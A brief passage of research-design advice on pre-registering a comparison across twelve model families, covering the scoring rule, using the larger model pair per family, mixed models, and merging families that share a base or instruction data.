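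Before running the test, the researcher should name the failure, the scoring rule and the main comparison. The main comparison could use the larger pair in each family, tested in plain text, counting each family once. The smaller pairs can then be used to test whether the effect depends on size, and a mixed model to estimate how much it varies between families. If two families share a base or most of their instruction data, they should count as one, and the researcher should add another family to keep the total at twelve.
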